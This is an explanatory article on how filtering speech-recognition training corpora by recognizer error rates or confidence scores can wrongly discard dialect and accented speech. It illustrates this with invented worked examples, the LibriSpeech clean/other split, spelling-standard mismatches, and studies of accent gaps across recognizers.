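# How model-based data filtering can exclude dialects and minority speech from speech-recognition training corpora

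## How is a speech-recognition training corpus built?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognizers, convert recorded speech into text. A recognizer learns from a training corpus, a large collection of recordings that are each paired with a text of what the speaker says. Much of this material now comes from the web, where many of the texts are wrong, so corpus builders often run an existing recognizer over the audio and discard the recordings on which it does badly. This removes a lot of bad data, but it can also remove clear recordings with correct texts, because the speaker uses a dialect that was rare in the recognizer's own training data. The next recognizer then can't learn the dialect from those recordings. Researchers have seldom counted directly whose recordings are discarded in this way, so much of the argument that filtering excludes dialects is inferred from how the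 filters work and how recognizers' accuracy differs between groups of speakers.

Dialects of a language differ in pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, while accents differ only in pronunciation. "Variety" covers both, as well as the standard language. Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accented Speech Recognition* that differences in pronunciation change the relation between sound and spelling, while dialect grammar and vocabulary also change which sequences of words are likely. Every variety follows rules, and none is a defective form of the standard. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly and "she working" means that she is at work now, so swapping them would be a mistake. Some speakers in rural Spain say *habrís* where standard Spanish has *habréis*. In *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026*, López and Luque (2026) keep the spoken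 form in their training text so that the text matches the audio.

### Audio paired with text

During training, the recognizer outputs text for a stretch of audio. The training procedure measures how far this output is from the reference transcript, the text that came with the recording, and adjusts the model to narrow the gap. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional method, though many systems first learn general features of speech from audio without any text. Whatever the reference transcript contains counts as the right answer. If a speaker says "I ain't seen him" and the transcript reads "I haven't seen him", training pushes the recognizer towards writing "haven't" for the sound of "ain't".

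Good reference transcripts are slow to produce. Trained subtitlers need on average 13 to 18 times the length of the audio, according to Poncelet and Van hamme (2025), in *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling*. That kept hand-transcribed corpora small. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, put the typical academic corpus at about 1,000 hours. They trained OpenAI's recognizer Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts found online. At the subtitlers' pace, transcribing that much audio by hand would have taken roughly 9 to 12 million hours.

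Developers had evidence that more training speech reduces errors. *KT-Speech-Crawler* (Lakomkin, Magg and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which increasing the training speech from 1,200 to 12,000 hours lowered the error rate from 13.9% to 8.5% on clean recordings and from 23.0% to 13.6% on noisy ones. Video sites offered a cheap source of captioned speech because people already upload captions to serve deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, help non-native speakers, or rank higher in searches.

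The share of audio with human captions has since fallen. In *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio in 147 languages. Only 3.7% of it had captions uploaded by users, compared with 20% in the previous version of the corpus. They suspect that automatic captions have become good enough for people to stop writing their own. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Granary* that an uploaded caption is not proof that a person wrote or checked it.

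### What goes wrong in web captions

The examples below are invented, but corpus builders report every one of these faults.

| Fault | In the audio | In the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | "She should lamb tonight." | "Use code FARM20 for 20% off!" |
| Shifted timestamps | "She should lamb tonight." | "lamb tonight, so I'll stay" |
| Paraphrase | "I ain't never lost one yet, me." | "I have never lost one." |
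| Machine-written caption | "Ann, the ram's in there." | "and the rams in there" |
| Music | a fiddle tune, no speech | "[cheerful music]" |
| Wrong language | "Bore da, bawb" (Welsh) | "Good morning, everyone" |

Lakomkin and colleagues found advertisements in place of captions, and they also found English subtitles on non-English speech. In the clips that passed their filters, the most common error was a missing or extra word or two at the beginning or end. In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) found captions that describe laughter or music but leave out the dialogue.

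Paraphrase is a different fault, because the caption's writer may have intended it. Poncelet and Van hamme explain that television subtitlers follow professional guidelines in shortening sentences, correcting grammar, dropping hesitations and turning dialect into standard language. The resulting subtitles suit viewers but are a poor word-for-word record. Zhao and Van Hamme (2025), in *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR*, add that the timing is often imprecise. They use subtitles only as hints to a model that produces its own transcript.

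Training on machine-written captions can pass one recognizer's errors on to the next. Li and colleagues trained one English model on user-uploaded captions and another on automatic ones, using 100,000 short clips for each. The first model got 14.9% of characters wrong, and the second got 32.3% wrong, mostly by leaving text out. Those captions date from several years ago, and automatic captions have improved since. To identify automatic captions, corpus builders look for signs such as text all in capitals or all in lower case, missing commas, or repeated lines.

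### One recording's way through the pipeline

Suppose a sheep farmer posts a twenty-minute video about lambing and her daughter uploads captions for it. A crawler, a program that searches the site automatically, finds the video through a keyword. Chen and colleagues take their keywords from each language's Wikipedia and accept only videos whose licence permits reuse. The crawler saves the audio and the timestamped captions. The audio is now part of the training pool, which is all the audio the builders have before filtering.

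A language check comes next. One model predicts which language is spoken in the recording, a step known as language identification (LID), and a second program predicts the language of the captions. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built an English corpus and kept only recordings for which both predictions were English. Radford and colleagues instead kept foreign speech with English text as training material for translation.

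Recognizers train on short pieces of audio, so software then cuts the video into segments at pauses or caption timestamps. It pairs each segment with the caption text from the same stretch of time. Whisper's segments were 30 seconds long. Simple rules can remove some segments at this point without a recognizer. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) lists six such rules in a pipeline for Swiss German broadcasts, covering silence, background noise, length, number of words, and captions that only give credits or music cues. Together they rejected 17.8% of the audio-text pairs, and silence accounted for nearly half of the rejections.

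An existing recognizer now transcribes what is left of the farmer's video. It is the filtering model, the model whose output decides which recordings stay in the corpus. Software compares its transcript of each segment with the daughter's caption, usually by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (present in the reference transcript, absent from the recognizer's output), I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. Say that the caption of one segment has ten words:

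- Reference transcript: the ewes stay in the barn until the lambs come
- Recognizer's output: the use stay in barn until all the lambs come

The recognizer substituted "use" for "ewes", deleted "the" before "barn", and inserted "all". That is three errors against ten reference words, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not add to N.

Character error rate (CER) is the same measure counted in characters. The sentence about the ewes has 46 characters, including spaces, and 11 single-character edits turn it into the recognizer's output, which gives a CER of about 24%. Builders prefer CER for languages such as Japanese, which is written without spaces between words.

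Both measures count differences in spelling, whether or not they matter. Builders therefore normalize the two texts first, for instance by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. On some test sets, Radford and colleagues saw the WER fall by as much as half after removing harmless differences in style. Rules can't resolve every difference. For example, "1,500" in a caption may stand for "fifteen hundred" or "one thousand five hundred", and builders can tell which only from the audio.

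Finally, the builders set a threshold for the error or score and discard any segment beyond it. The worked example in NVIDIA's *WER Filtering*, a page of instructions for the company's data-curation software, keeps every segment with an error rate of 30% or less. The farmer's segment would narrowly pass, but one more recognition error would exclude it, even though every word of its caption is correct. The instructions advise users to check beforehand that the recognizer suits the language and the kind of speech.

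Builders set thresholds mostly by trial and inspection. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a separate threshold for each data source in its own multilingual corpus. The team chose these thresholds after looking at samples. Builders can also apply a threshold to units larger than a segment. Lakomkin and colleagues compared the captions with a machine transcript for three random phrases from each video, and discarded the whole video if the two differed too much. Under such a rule, three badly recognized phrases could remove all twenty minutes of the farmer's speech from the corpus.

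### Three ways to filter with a recognizer

The farmer's video was checked by comparing a machine transcript with its human caption. This method assumes that even a rough machine transcript follows the speech closely enough to reveal a caption that does not. The type of error can also help identify the fault. In a corpus of children's speech, *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026) treats many insertions as a sign that the transcript omits some of the speech, and many deletions as a sign that it contains words missing from the audio. Its filter drops a clip when either count exceeds a quarter of the number of reference words, and ignores substitutions.

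Builders have used such comparisons for over a decade because they often work. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports that an early version of its filter lowered the error rate of the English transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the examples. Ngo and colleagues trained a small model on their English web data with and without the filter. Filtering removed 54.8% of the hours and lowered the model's average WER over 14 test sets from 37.2% to 20.7%.

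If a recording has no caption, or one the builders don't trust, they can use a recognizer to generate the training text, which is called a pseudo-label. In *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025) train a model on the transcribed speech they have, then use it to label thousands of hours more. Pseudo-labels have no human text to be checked against, so some builders run a second recognizer and keep a segment only if the two machine transcripts agree. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *TouchASP*, argue that two models are much less likely to be wrong at the same time than one model is to be wrong, and that poor audio makes their outputs diverge. They kept 51.6% of 1.26 million hours this way. Builders were still filtering by agreement between two transcription passes in late 2026, for example in *LongCap* (2026). However,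 agreement doesn't directly measure correctness. Two recognizers with similar training data may make the same mistake, in which case the segment is kept with the wrong text. If an unfamiliar dialect leads them to make different mistakes, the segment is discarded even when the audio is good.

A filter can also rely on the model's own confidence. Many recognizers output, for each short time step, a probability for every character and for a blank. Given a transcript, software finds the most probable alignment of its characters with the audio and averages the logarithms of the probabilities along that alignment. A score near zero means that the model assigns the transcript a high probability. A score of −2, using natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per step. This method doesn't count wrong words, because the recognizer doesn't produce a transcript of its own.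 Chen and colleagues tried filters of this type on YODAS v3, discarding the worst-scoring 10, 20 or 30% of the material. In six of the seven languages they tested, all but English, the models trained without such a filter performed best. The benefit that Ngo and colleagues measured therefore does not extend to every corpus or every filter.

López and Luque applied a confidence filter to 14,487 short clips from interviews with mostly elderly people in rural Spain. Human reviewers had already gone over the transcripts. With the threshold at −2, 23.6% of the clips failed, so the retention rate, the share of a group's recordings that passes the filter, was 76.4%. López and Luque used the failed clips in the first round of training but not in the second. Some of the transcripts had faults, such as text that had slipped into a neighbouring clip, but manual checks had found that text and audio generally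 matched. López and Luque state that low scores reflect difficult audio and difficult alignment as well as transcription errors, and that any bias in the scoring model carries over into the selection. They did not sort the failed clips by cause, so their figures don't show how many failed because of dialect.

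## How can a filter mistake a dialect for a bad recording?

Neither the confidence scores of the clips from rural Spain nor an error rate shows why a clip failed. A recognizer's output can differ from a caption because the audio is too poor to make out, the caption doesn't match what the speaker said, the recognizer misheard clear speech, or the recognizer and the caption's writer spelled the same words differently. An error rate combines all these differences, and the filter checks only the total against its threshold.

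### One sentence, four causes

Suppose the sheep farmer lives in the north of England and says, "Our lad saw t'owd yow down by t'beck." In standard spelling, this is "our lad saw the old ewe down by the beck" (a beck is a stream). The table shows the text for four invented clips of the sentence, after software has removed capitals and punctuation.

| Cause | Caption | Recognizer's output | Errors |
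|---|---|---|---|
| Bad audio (a tractor drowns out the end) | our lad saw the old ewe down by the beck | our lad saw the old ewe | 4 deletions |
| Wrong caption | our lad saw the old ewe and her two lambs | our lad saw the old ewe down by the beck | 4 substitutions |
| Recognizer error | our lad saw the old ewe down by the beck | are lad saw the odd you down by the back | 4 substitutions |
| Different spelling | our lad saw t owd yow down by t beck | our lad saw the old ewe down by the beck | 4 substitutions |

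Every row has a ten-word caption and four errors, so the WER is always 40%. With the 30% threshold from NVIDIA's worked example, the filter discards all four clips.

The clip with the wrong caption deserves to be discarded, because it would train the next recognizer on the wrong words. The tractor clip probably does too, since nobody can hear the last four words of its caption. The misheard clip does not, because it is hard but valid speech, meaning intelligible audio with a correct transcript that the filtering model nevertheless gets wrong. The clip in dialect spelling is less clear-cut. Its caption is the closest of the four to what the farmer said. If the rest of the corpus uses standard spelling, the builders may want to respell the caption, but the spelling doesn't justify discarding the audio.

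Sorting the errors by type helps only a little. A filter that ignores substitutions, like the one for the children's speech in *CHILDES-Aligned*, would drop the tractor clip and keep both dialect clips. It would also keep the wrong caption, because that caption has the same number of words as the sentence. The filter would catch the many wrong captions that are much longer or shorter than the speech.

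### With a caption and without one

If the misheard clip came with a caption, builders who discard it throw away a correct human transcript because a machine made mistakes. *The People's Speech* (2021) describes a filter of this type for English. To train a test model, the team selected 20,000 hours of audio in which the character error rate between the transcript and a pretrained recognizer's output was at most 20%. The farmer's misheard sentence would just pass, because its four wrong words amount to 8 edits in 40 characters, or 20%.

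When a recognizer and a human caption agree, both are probably right. *The Development of the Cambridge University Alignment Systems* describes aligning a recognizer's output with television subtitles and supplying confidence scores to show where the subtitles were accurate enough for training. Disagreement is much weaker evidence about the caption, because either text could be wrong. The more often the recognizer errs on a speaker's dialect, the less a disagreement reveals about the caption.

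If the clip has no caption, its training text is a pseudo-label, and the farmer's sentence would enter the corpus as "are lad saw the odd you down by the back". Four of the ten words are wrong, and a model trained on many such clips would learn to write "you" when a northern farmer says "yow". Builders who drop the clip are right to reject the text, but they also lose the farmer's speech, and the next recognizer may transcribe her dialect just as badly.

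A looser threshold would therefore help for captioned clips, which already have the correct text. For uncaptioned clips, it would add wrong text to the corpus, so someone would first have to transcribe them again or run a recognizer that handles the dialect well.

### How half of LibriSpeech came to be called "clean"

LibriSpeech is probably the best-known corpus in which a recognizer's errors determined how people describe the recordings. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Librispeech* (2015). It contains 1,000 hours of English from LibriVox, where volunteers read public-domain books aloud. The corpus has "clean" and "other" parts, each with its own training and test recordings. Researchers have reported results on the two test sets, test-clean and test-other, for years.

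Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025), in *Quantizing Whisper*, describe how the corpus builders made the split. They ran a recognizer on the audiobooks. Its acoustic model, which relates audio to speech sounds, was trained on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, and its simple model of word sequences was based on the books' own text. The builders then ranked the speakers by WER and divided them into two roughly equal groups, labeling the group with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other".

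The builders drew test-clean speakers at random from the "clean" group. For test-other, they used the third quartile of the ranking, where error rates are just above the median. Even the test set meant to be hard therefore excludes the quarter of speakers with the highest error rates.

No step in this procedure measures noise. In the corpus's October 2014 README file, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, Panayotov wrote that the "clean" recordings were "supposedly" cleaner on average and US-accented, and that the sorting used "very crude automated means". He described the "other" training set as speech that missed the "clean" label "for some (possibly wrong) reason".

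So the documentation itself associates "clean" with a US accent. It does not report how many speakers with other accents ended up in each half, and they can't easily be counted from the corpus. According to notes for a LibriSpeech training recipe hosted by Avignon University, most of the accents are US English, but the corpus does not mark them. It is reasonable to infer that a model trained on *Wall Street Journal* readings put some speakers in "other" because of their accents, but counting them would require someone to listen to the recordings and label the speakers.

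*LibriTTS* (Zen, Dang and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that "clean" doesn't mean quiet. The researchers wanted recordings for training speech synthesizers, for which background noise is a serious problem. They noticed significant noise in some "clean" files and attributed this to the WER ranking. They then estimated the noise from the sound wave, without a recognizer, and removed "clean" sentences in which the speech had less than 100 times the power of the noise (20 decibels). This removed 65,718 of the 262,107 sentences in the larger "clean" training set, or about a quarter. Their limit for the "other" set was far more lenient, so their counts don't show which half is noisier.

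Zen and colleagues also ran a newer recognizer over the recordings and required its output to match the book's text word for word. About 30% of the sentences in the "clean" set failed this check, compared with 38% in the "other" set. So this check also rejected more of the speech that the *Wall Street Journal* model had transcribed less accurately. Some failures will have come from readers' slips or errors in the text, and the counts don't separate these from recognition errors.

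The "other" recordings are harder for people as well. In *Deep Speech 2*, human transcribers had a WER of 5.83% on test-clean and 12.69% on test-other. This suggests that the ranking reflects more than the peculiarities of one old model. But the recordings may not be poor, since an unfamiliar accent can also be hard for people to understand.

Later recognizers show that most of test-other is usable speech. In *Libriheavy*, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of model on different amounts of LibriVox audio. Its WER on test-other fell from 9.89% with 509 hours of training speech to 3.36% with 50,794 hours. A model could hardly match more than 96% of the words in the transcripts if many of the recordings were unintelligible or many of the transcripts were wrong. Much of what earlier models got wrong in test-other was therefore hard but valid speech. The result doesn't extend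 to the speakers with the highest error rates, because test-other leaves them out.

LibriSpeech's builders labelled some speakers "other" but kept them in the corpus. Other researchers can turn the label into a filter by using only the "clean" part, as Zen and colleagues did when they trained their synthesizers. Kang and colleagues used the same method to choose "clean" and "other" speakers for the test sets of their own, much larger corpus. The label is also easy to misread. Söhler and colleagues explain the WER ranking correctly, but when they discuss their results they call test-other "acoustically challenging", as if the difficulty lay in the sound.

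### When the spelling differs

Audiobooks come with a printed text in standard spelling. Many dialects have no standard spelling, and even a language may have more than one. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google (2025) examined how this affects speech data by auditing three public collections: Common Voice, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. Native speakers of around 40 languages reviewed 100 random sentences from each language's data.

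Norwegian is the simplest of their cases because it has two established written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. One of their examples means "Have I covered myself with song and playing the harp":

- Bokmål: Har jeg dekket meg med sang og harpespill
- Nynorsk: Har eg dekt meg med song og harpespel

Four of the eight words differ between Nynorsk and Bokmål. If the caption is in Nynorsk, a recognizer that writes Bokmål will have a word error rate of 50% even if it identified every word.

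Lau and colleagues tested a recognizer trained on Bokmål data. Its word error rate was 23.8% on the Norwegian part of FLEURS, where most sentences are in Bokmål, and 49.1% on the Norwegian part of Common Voice, where most are in Nynorsk. The rates of deleted and inserted words were almost the same in both, but the substitution rate was 10% on FLEURS and 35% on Common Voice. The team found that most of the substitutions were spelling variants. The two collections also differ in other ways, so spelling may not explain the whole gap.

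Builders can convert between two established standards with a word list, but this is much harder for a dialect that people rarely write. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test collection with ten hours of speech for each of six Chinese dialect groups. Some of these dialects have no unified writing system, so the transcripts often use Chinese characters that approximate the sound. Several characters may fit equally well, so two competent transcribers, or a transcriber and a recognizer, can write the same sentence differently. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that character error rate does not adequately measure whether a recognizer has understood such speech.

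The reference transcripts for the Min dialects are Mandarin translations, because the relation between characters and pronunciation was considered too complex. A recognizer that wrote down Min as spoken would therefore get a high character error rate (CER), and one that translated it into Mandarin would get a low one. The systems that Tu and colleagues tested had CERs between 27.72% and 94.74% on Min. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to recognizing the speech and how much to translating it.

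Taiwanese Southern Min, which belongs to this group, shows how a missing standard can damage the training text. People write it in Chinese characters, in Latin letters, or in a mixture. Taiwan's Ministry of Education published recommended characters between 2007 and 2009, but Lau and colleagues found that the community had not agreed on a standard by early 2025. The Common Voice contributors told them that most speakers are not proficient in reading or writing the language, and that the rest differ in which script they prefer. The contributors wrote each prompt in both characters and Latin letters so that as many people as possible could take part, but the volunteers apparently read it aloud only once.

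Half of each such text therefore has no counterpart in the audio. For example, the phrase for eating a meal is 食飯 in Chinese characters and *tsiah-png* in Latin letters without tone marks. A prompt with both versions has two characters and eight letters, leaving out the hyphen and the space. A recognizer that correctly writes only the characters omits the eight letters, for a CER of 80%, while one that correctly writes only the letters omits the two characters, for a CER of 20%. With a threshold of 50%, the clip would be kept or rejected depending on which script the recognizer uses. A filter that rejects the clip has detected a real mismatch between text and audio, but the speaker did nothing wrong, and the builders could repair the clip by deleting one of the two versions from its text.

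### When the caption is in the standard language

Subtitlers often turn dialect into the standard language, as Poncelet and Van hamme explained. In some communities, most people also write in the standard language. Lau and colleagues give the example of Hong Kong, where people speak Cantonese in daily life but use Standard Written Chinese, largely based on Mandarin, for formal writing. A collection labelled "Cantonese" may therefore contain little written Cantonese. When the researchers ran a classifier on the 3,120 Cantonese-labelled sentences in FLEURS, it identified about 90% as Standard Written Chinese and none as Cantonese. Almost all the text labelled Egyptian Arabic was also in the standard language, Modern Standard Arabic.

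Whisper sometimes writes Cantonese speech in Standard Written Chinese and sometimes doesn't, which Lau and colleagues blame on this sort of confusion. A filter that uses such a recognizer may reject a faithful caption. "He isn't here" is 佢唔喺度 in written Cantonese and 他不在這裏 in Standard Written Chinese, with no characters in common. If the caption is in Cantonese and the recognizer writes the standard version, the comparison counts four substitutions and one insertion against the caption's four characters. The character error rate (CER) is 125%, although the recognizer's output has the right meaning.

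A caption in Standard Written Chinese would have matched perfectly. Similarly, if the northern farmer's daughter writes "t'owd yow", the clip fails with a WER of 40%, but if she writes "the old ewe", the WER is 0%. A filter based on a recognizer that writes the standard language can therefore keep recordings of dialect speakers while removing captions that record dialect words. This follows from how the error rate works, and neither Lau and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues measured how often it happens.

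### What if dialect speakers also have worse recordings?

The invented clips had one fault each, but a real recording may have several. Dialect speakers might more often record with cheap microphones, outdoors, or in crowded rooms. If so, a filter could reject many of their recordings for poor sound quality, and a critic who blamed the dialect would be wrong about the cause.

Comparisons between groups of speakers seldom hold everything else equal. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that strong recognizers have a word error rate of about 2–3% on LibriSpeech's test-clean set but about 38% on Nepali-accented English. The paper cautions that this comparison does not isolate accent, partly because the LibriSpeech figures come from the models' published descriptions and not from the same test procedure. Aksënova and colleagues point out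 more generally that linguistic features are difficult to separate from the other things that affect recognition.

Lau and colleagues also found that data quality tends to be lower for languages with less institutional support, such as a ministry or academy that sets a spelling standard. Only 48.3% of the 21 hours of Taiwanese Southern Min audio was speech, partly because the short prompts leave silence at both ends of a clip. But languages with more support can have poor recordings too. Less than half of the Danish audio in FLEURS was speech, and the team found that the speakers were too far from the microphone.

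Rejection rates alone can't show whether a filter is mistaking a dialect for a bad recording. If a filter discards twice as many clips from dialect speakers as from standard speakers, the dialect may account for all, some or none of the difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare recordings of both groups with similar equipment, surroundings and material, or listen to the discarded clips.

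The filter can treat dialect speakers unfairly even when noise contributes to a rejection, because errors from noise and dialect can add up. Suppose that wind noise makes the recognizer get two words in ten wrong, that the farmer's dialect makes it get another two wrong, and that the filter rejects clips with a WER above 30%. A standard speaker in the wind and the farmer indoors each have a WER of 20%, so their clips stay in the corpus. The farmer in the wind has a WER of 40%, so that clip is removed. Real errors won't add up this neatly, but the example shows why it may be impossible to attribute a rejection to noise or dialect alone, since the farmer's clip would have passed if either had been absent.

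Noise is also not always a good reason to discard a clip. When the words are audible and the caption is correct, training on a noisy recording can help a recognizer handle noise. If dialect speakers do tend to have cheaper microphones, a recognizer meant to serve them will need training recordings that sound like theirs.

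## How much worse do recognizers do on dialects and minority speech?

Dialect can push a clip over a filter's error threshold only if the recognizer makes more errors on the dialect than on the standard language. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognizers on the speech of Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (cited in Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the acoustic models. Companies have replaced those recognizers several times since, so the figures are out of date.

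### Sixteen recognizers from four years

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer recognizers had closed such gaps. They tested 16 models released between October 2021 and November 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. They divided four collections of accented English recordings into eight test datasets. Seven mainly cover people who speak English as a second language, and the eighth, OpenSLR83, covers native accents from Britain and Ireland.

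In each dataset, the researchers compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The standard was southern British English in OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English in the other datasets. Averaged over the 16 recognizers, the WER gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English in sentences from *The Little Prince*. The other accents in each dataset had smaller gaps.

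Metzger and colleagues then calculated the correlation between release date and gap. A value of −1 would mean that every new recognizer had a smaller gap than the one before. The decline was statistically significant in only two datasets: OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the read sentences in the L2-Arctic collection (−0.60). In L2-Arctic, though, the recognizer that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a WER 10 points higher than on US English. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and the newest model, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, was back at the four-year average of 9.2 points. Sixteen models are few for such a test, so it could have missed a slow decline in the other six datasets.

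Some newer recognizers did much worse than older ones. Metzger and colleagues took every pair of models in which the later one had the higher WER and averaged the increases. In one comparison, US speakers and speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read English sentences from two lists made for hearing tests. The average increase for Nkore speakers was 11.8 points on one list and 14.1 on the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.7 points for US speakers. The average increase was larger for the comparison accent than for the standard accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six.

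The largest setback, again on Nkore-accented English, was 65 points between OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 and Meta's MMS, which came out five months later. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard tests. High scores on such tests don't guarantee accuracy on accented speech either. NVIDIA's Canary had an error rate of about 5% on a public leaderboard, but it transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", while Whisper Large v2 got it right.

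These comparisons suggest that a corpus builder can't assume a newer filtering model treats accents more evenly. They don't show that any one company's recognizers got worse, because they mix products from different developers.

Most of the evidence also comes from people reading aloud. The only spontaneous speech was 22 samples of people describing pictures, and the only US sample for comparison with these was a recording of one of the researchers.

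### Why a better average doesn't close the gap

An average error rate mostly reflects the speakers who make up most of the test. Suppose 95% of the words in a test come from standard speakers and 5% from speakers of a minority accent. If the WER falls from 8% to 4% for the standard speakers and rises from 25% to 30% for the others, the overall WER still falls from 8.9% to 5.3%. Metzger and colleagues argue that such setbacks go unnoticed because developers always test mainstream US English and only sometimes test other accents.

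A comparison of 14 accents shows how this can happen with real recognizers. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had 156 people act out unscripted calls between customers and service agents. Everyone used the same online platform, and the transcribers followed the same rules for every accent, so the groups are easier to compare than in most studies. The researchers ran 12 openly available recognizers on the calls. The table gives the WER (%) for eight accents and the average across all 14.

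| Accent | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Mean of 12 recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 9.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| General American | 11.0 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Southern US | 13.7 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Canadian | 16.4 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| African American | 14.6 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Indian | 33.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Scottish | 17.4 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
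| Singaporean | 15.9 | 18.0 | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| All 14 accents | 16.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 | |

From Whisper Large v2 to v3, the average WER fell by one percentage point, but WER rose for seven of the 14 accents, including African American and Singaporean English. A large improvement on Indian English outweighed these losses. Without that improvement, the average would have risen from 14.7% to 15.3%. Some of this may be due to how software cut up the calls, which Whisper is sensitive to. When people cut the recordings by hand, the average WER was 10.7% for v3 and 18.5% for v2.

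Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the best of the 12, had a lower WER than Whisper Large v3 on every accent. The gap between Singaporean and General American English was 8.1 percentage points for Whisper and 5.9 for Qwen, but Qwen's gap was larger in relative terms. Whisper's WER was 1.8 times as high on Singaporean English as on General American, and Qwen's was 2.2 times as high.

Differences of two or three points in this table may not be reliable, since most accents have only 10 to 16 speakers. Canadian English is usually close to General American, yet the mean WER for the Canadians was almost as high as for the African American speakers. Individual voices or recordings may account for part of the gap between either group and the General American speakers. The Australians had a lower mean WER than the General American speakers.

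### Dialects and accents outside American English

One of the clearest comparisons comes from Germany. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler et al., 2025) tests recognizers on bedtime stories from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Professional speakers read some of the stories in Franconian, Bavarian or Swabian dialect and others in Standard German, so the two sets are similar in style and probably in sound quality. The researchers scored the recognizers' output against a Standard German text in both cases. Whisper Large v3, the best model they tested, had a word error rate (WER) of 31% on the dialects and 9% on Standard German. The sample is small, with four hours of dialect from 19 speakers and half an hour of Standard German.

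Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, used a 72-hour corpus of spontaneous speech from 160 speakers from the Newcastle area in northern England. They tried four recognizers on a tenth of the corpus and ran the best one, a commercial service called Rev AI, on all of it. Set to British English, Rev AI had an average WER of 31.95% on the whole corpus. On the smaller sample, the recognizers from Google and Deepgram had WERs between 40% and 60%. Unscripted conversation is difficult for recognizers in any variety, and the study had no comparable recordings of standard speakers, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the WER is due to the dialect.

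*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* has the same limitation, because its comparison with LibriSpeech is not controlled. The dataset contains recordings of 57 people who each responded to 22 prompts, nearly all of them sentences to read aloud. Four open recognizers had WERs ranging from 38% to 55% on these recordings. Heavy noise is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors, because a listening check rated 93% of the sessions as clean or only mildly noisy. Most of the participants were young and well educated, so the results may differ for other Nepali speakers.

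The gap is much smaller in Spanish. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) compared YouTube's automatic captions with human transcripts for about six and a half hours of uploaded speech from 278 people. The WER ranged from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinians. Chilean Spanish, which has a reputation for being hard to follow, had a WER of 22%.

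Even this small gap may not be due to dialect. When Jimenez and Kern controlled for the loudness of the recordings, none of the differences between countries remained statistically significant. Loudness can vary with the speaker, but also with the microphone and the distance from it. The type of speech also differed, since the Mexican recordings came from public talks while most of the other speakers read prepared sentences. The Puerto Rican figure is based on five women.

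### Pronunciation or grammar?

Recognizers may fail on a dialect because its sounds, words or grammar are unfamiliar. Scott and colleagues tested pronunciation by itself, using recordings of 16 people from the US Pacific Northwest: four African American, four white, four ChicanX (of Mexican descent) and four Yakama, a Native American people. Everyone read the same list of words, each placed between "write" and "today", so grammar and vocabulary were the same for all groups. In 2022, the researchers ran four commercial recognizers on the recordings and got the following WERs, in percent.

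| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| White | 14 | 7 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| ChicanX | 24 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Yakama | 24 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

Most of the gaps are in the same direction and agree with the earlier result for identical phrases, so pronunciation alone can apparently make a recognizer less accurate for a group. But each group had four speakers, so one unusual voice can change a figure noticeably. IBM's recognizer also did equally well on Black and white speakers.

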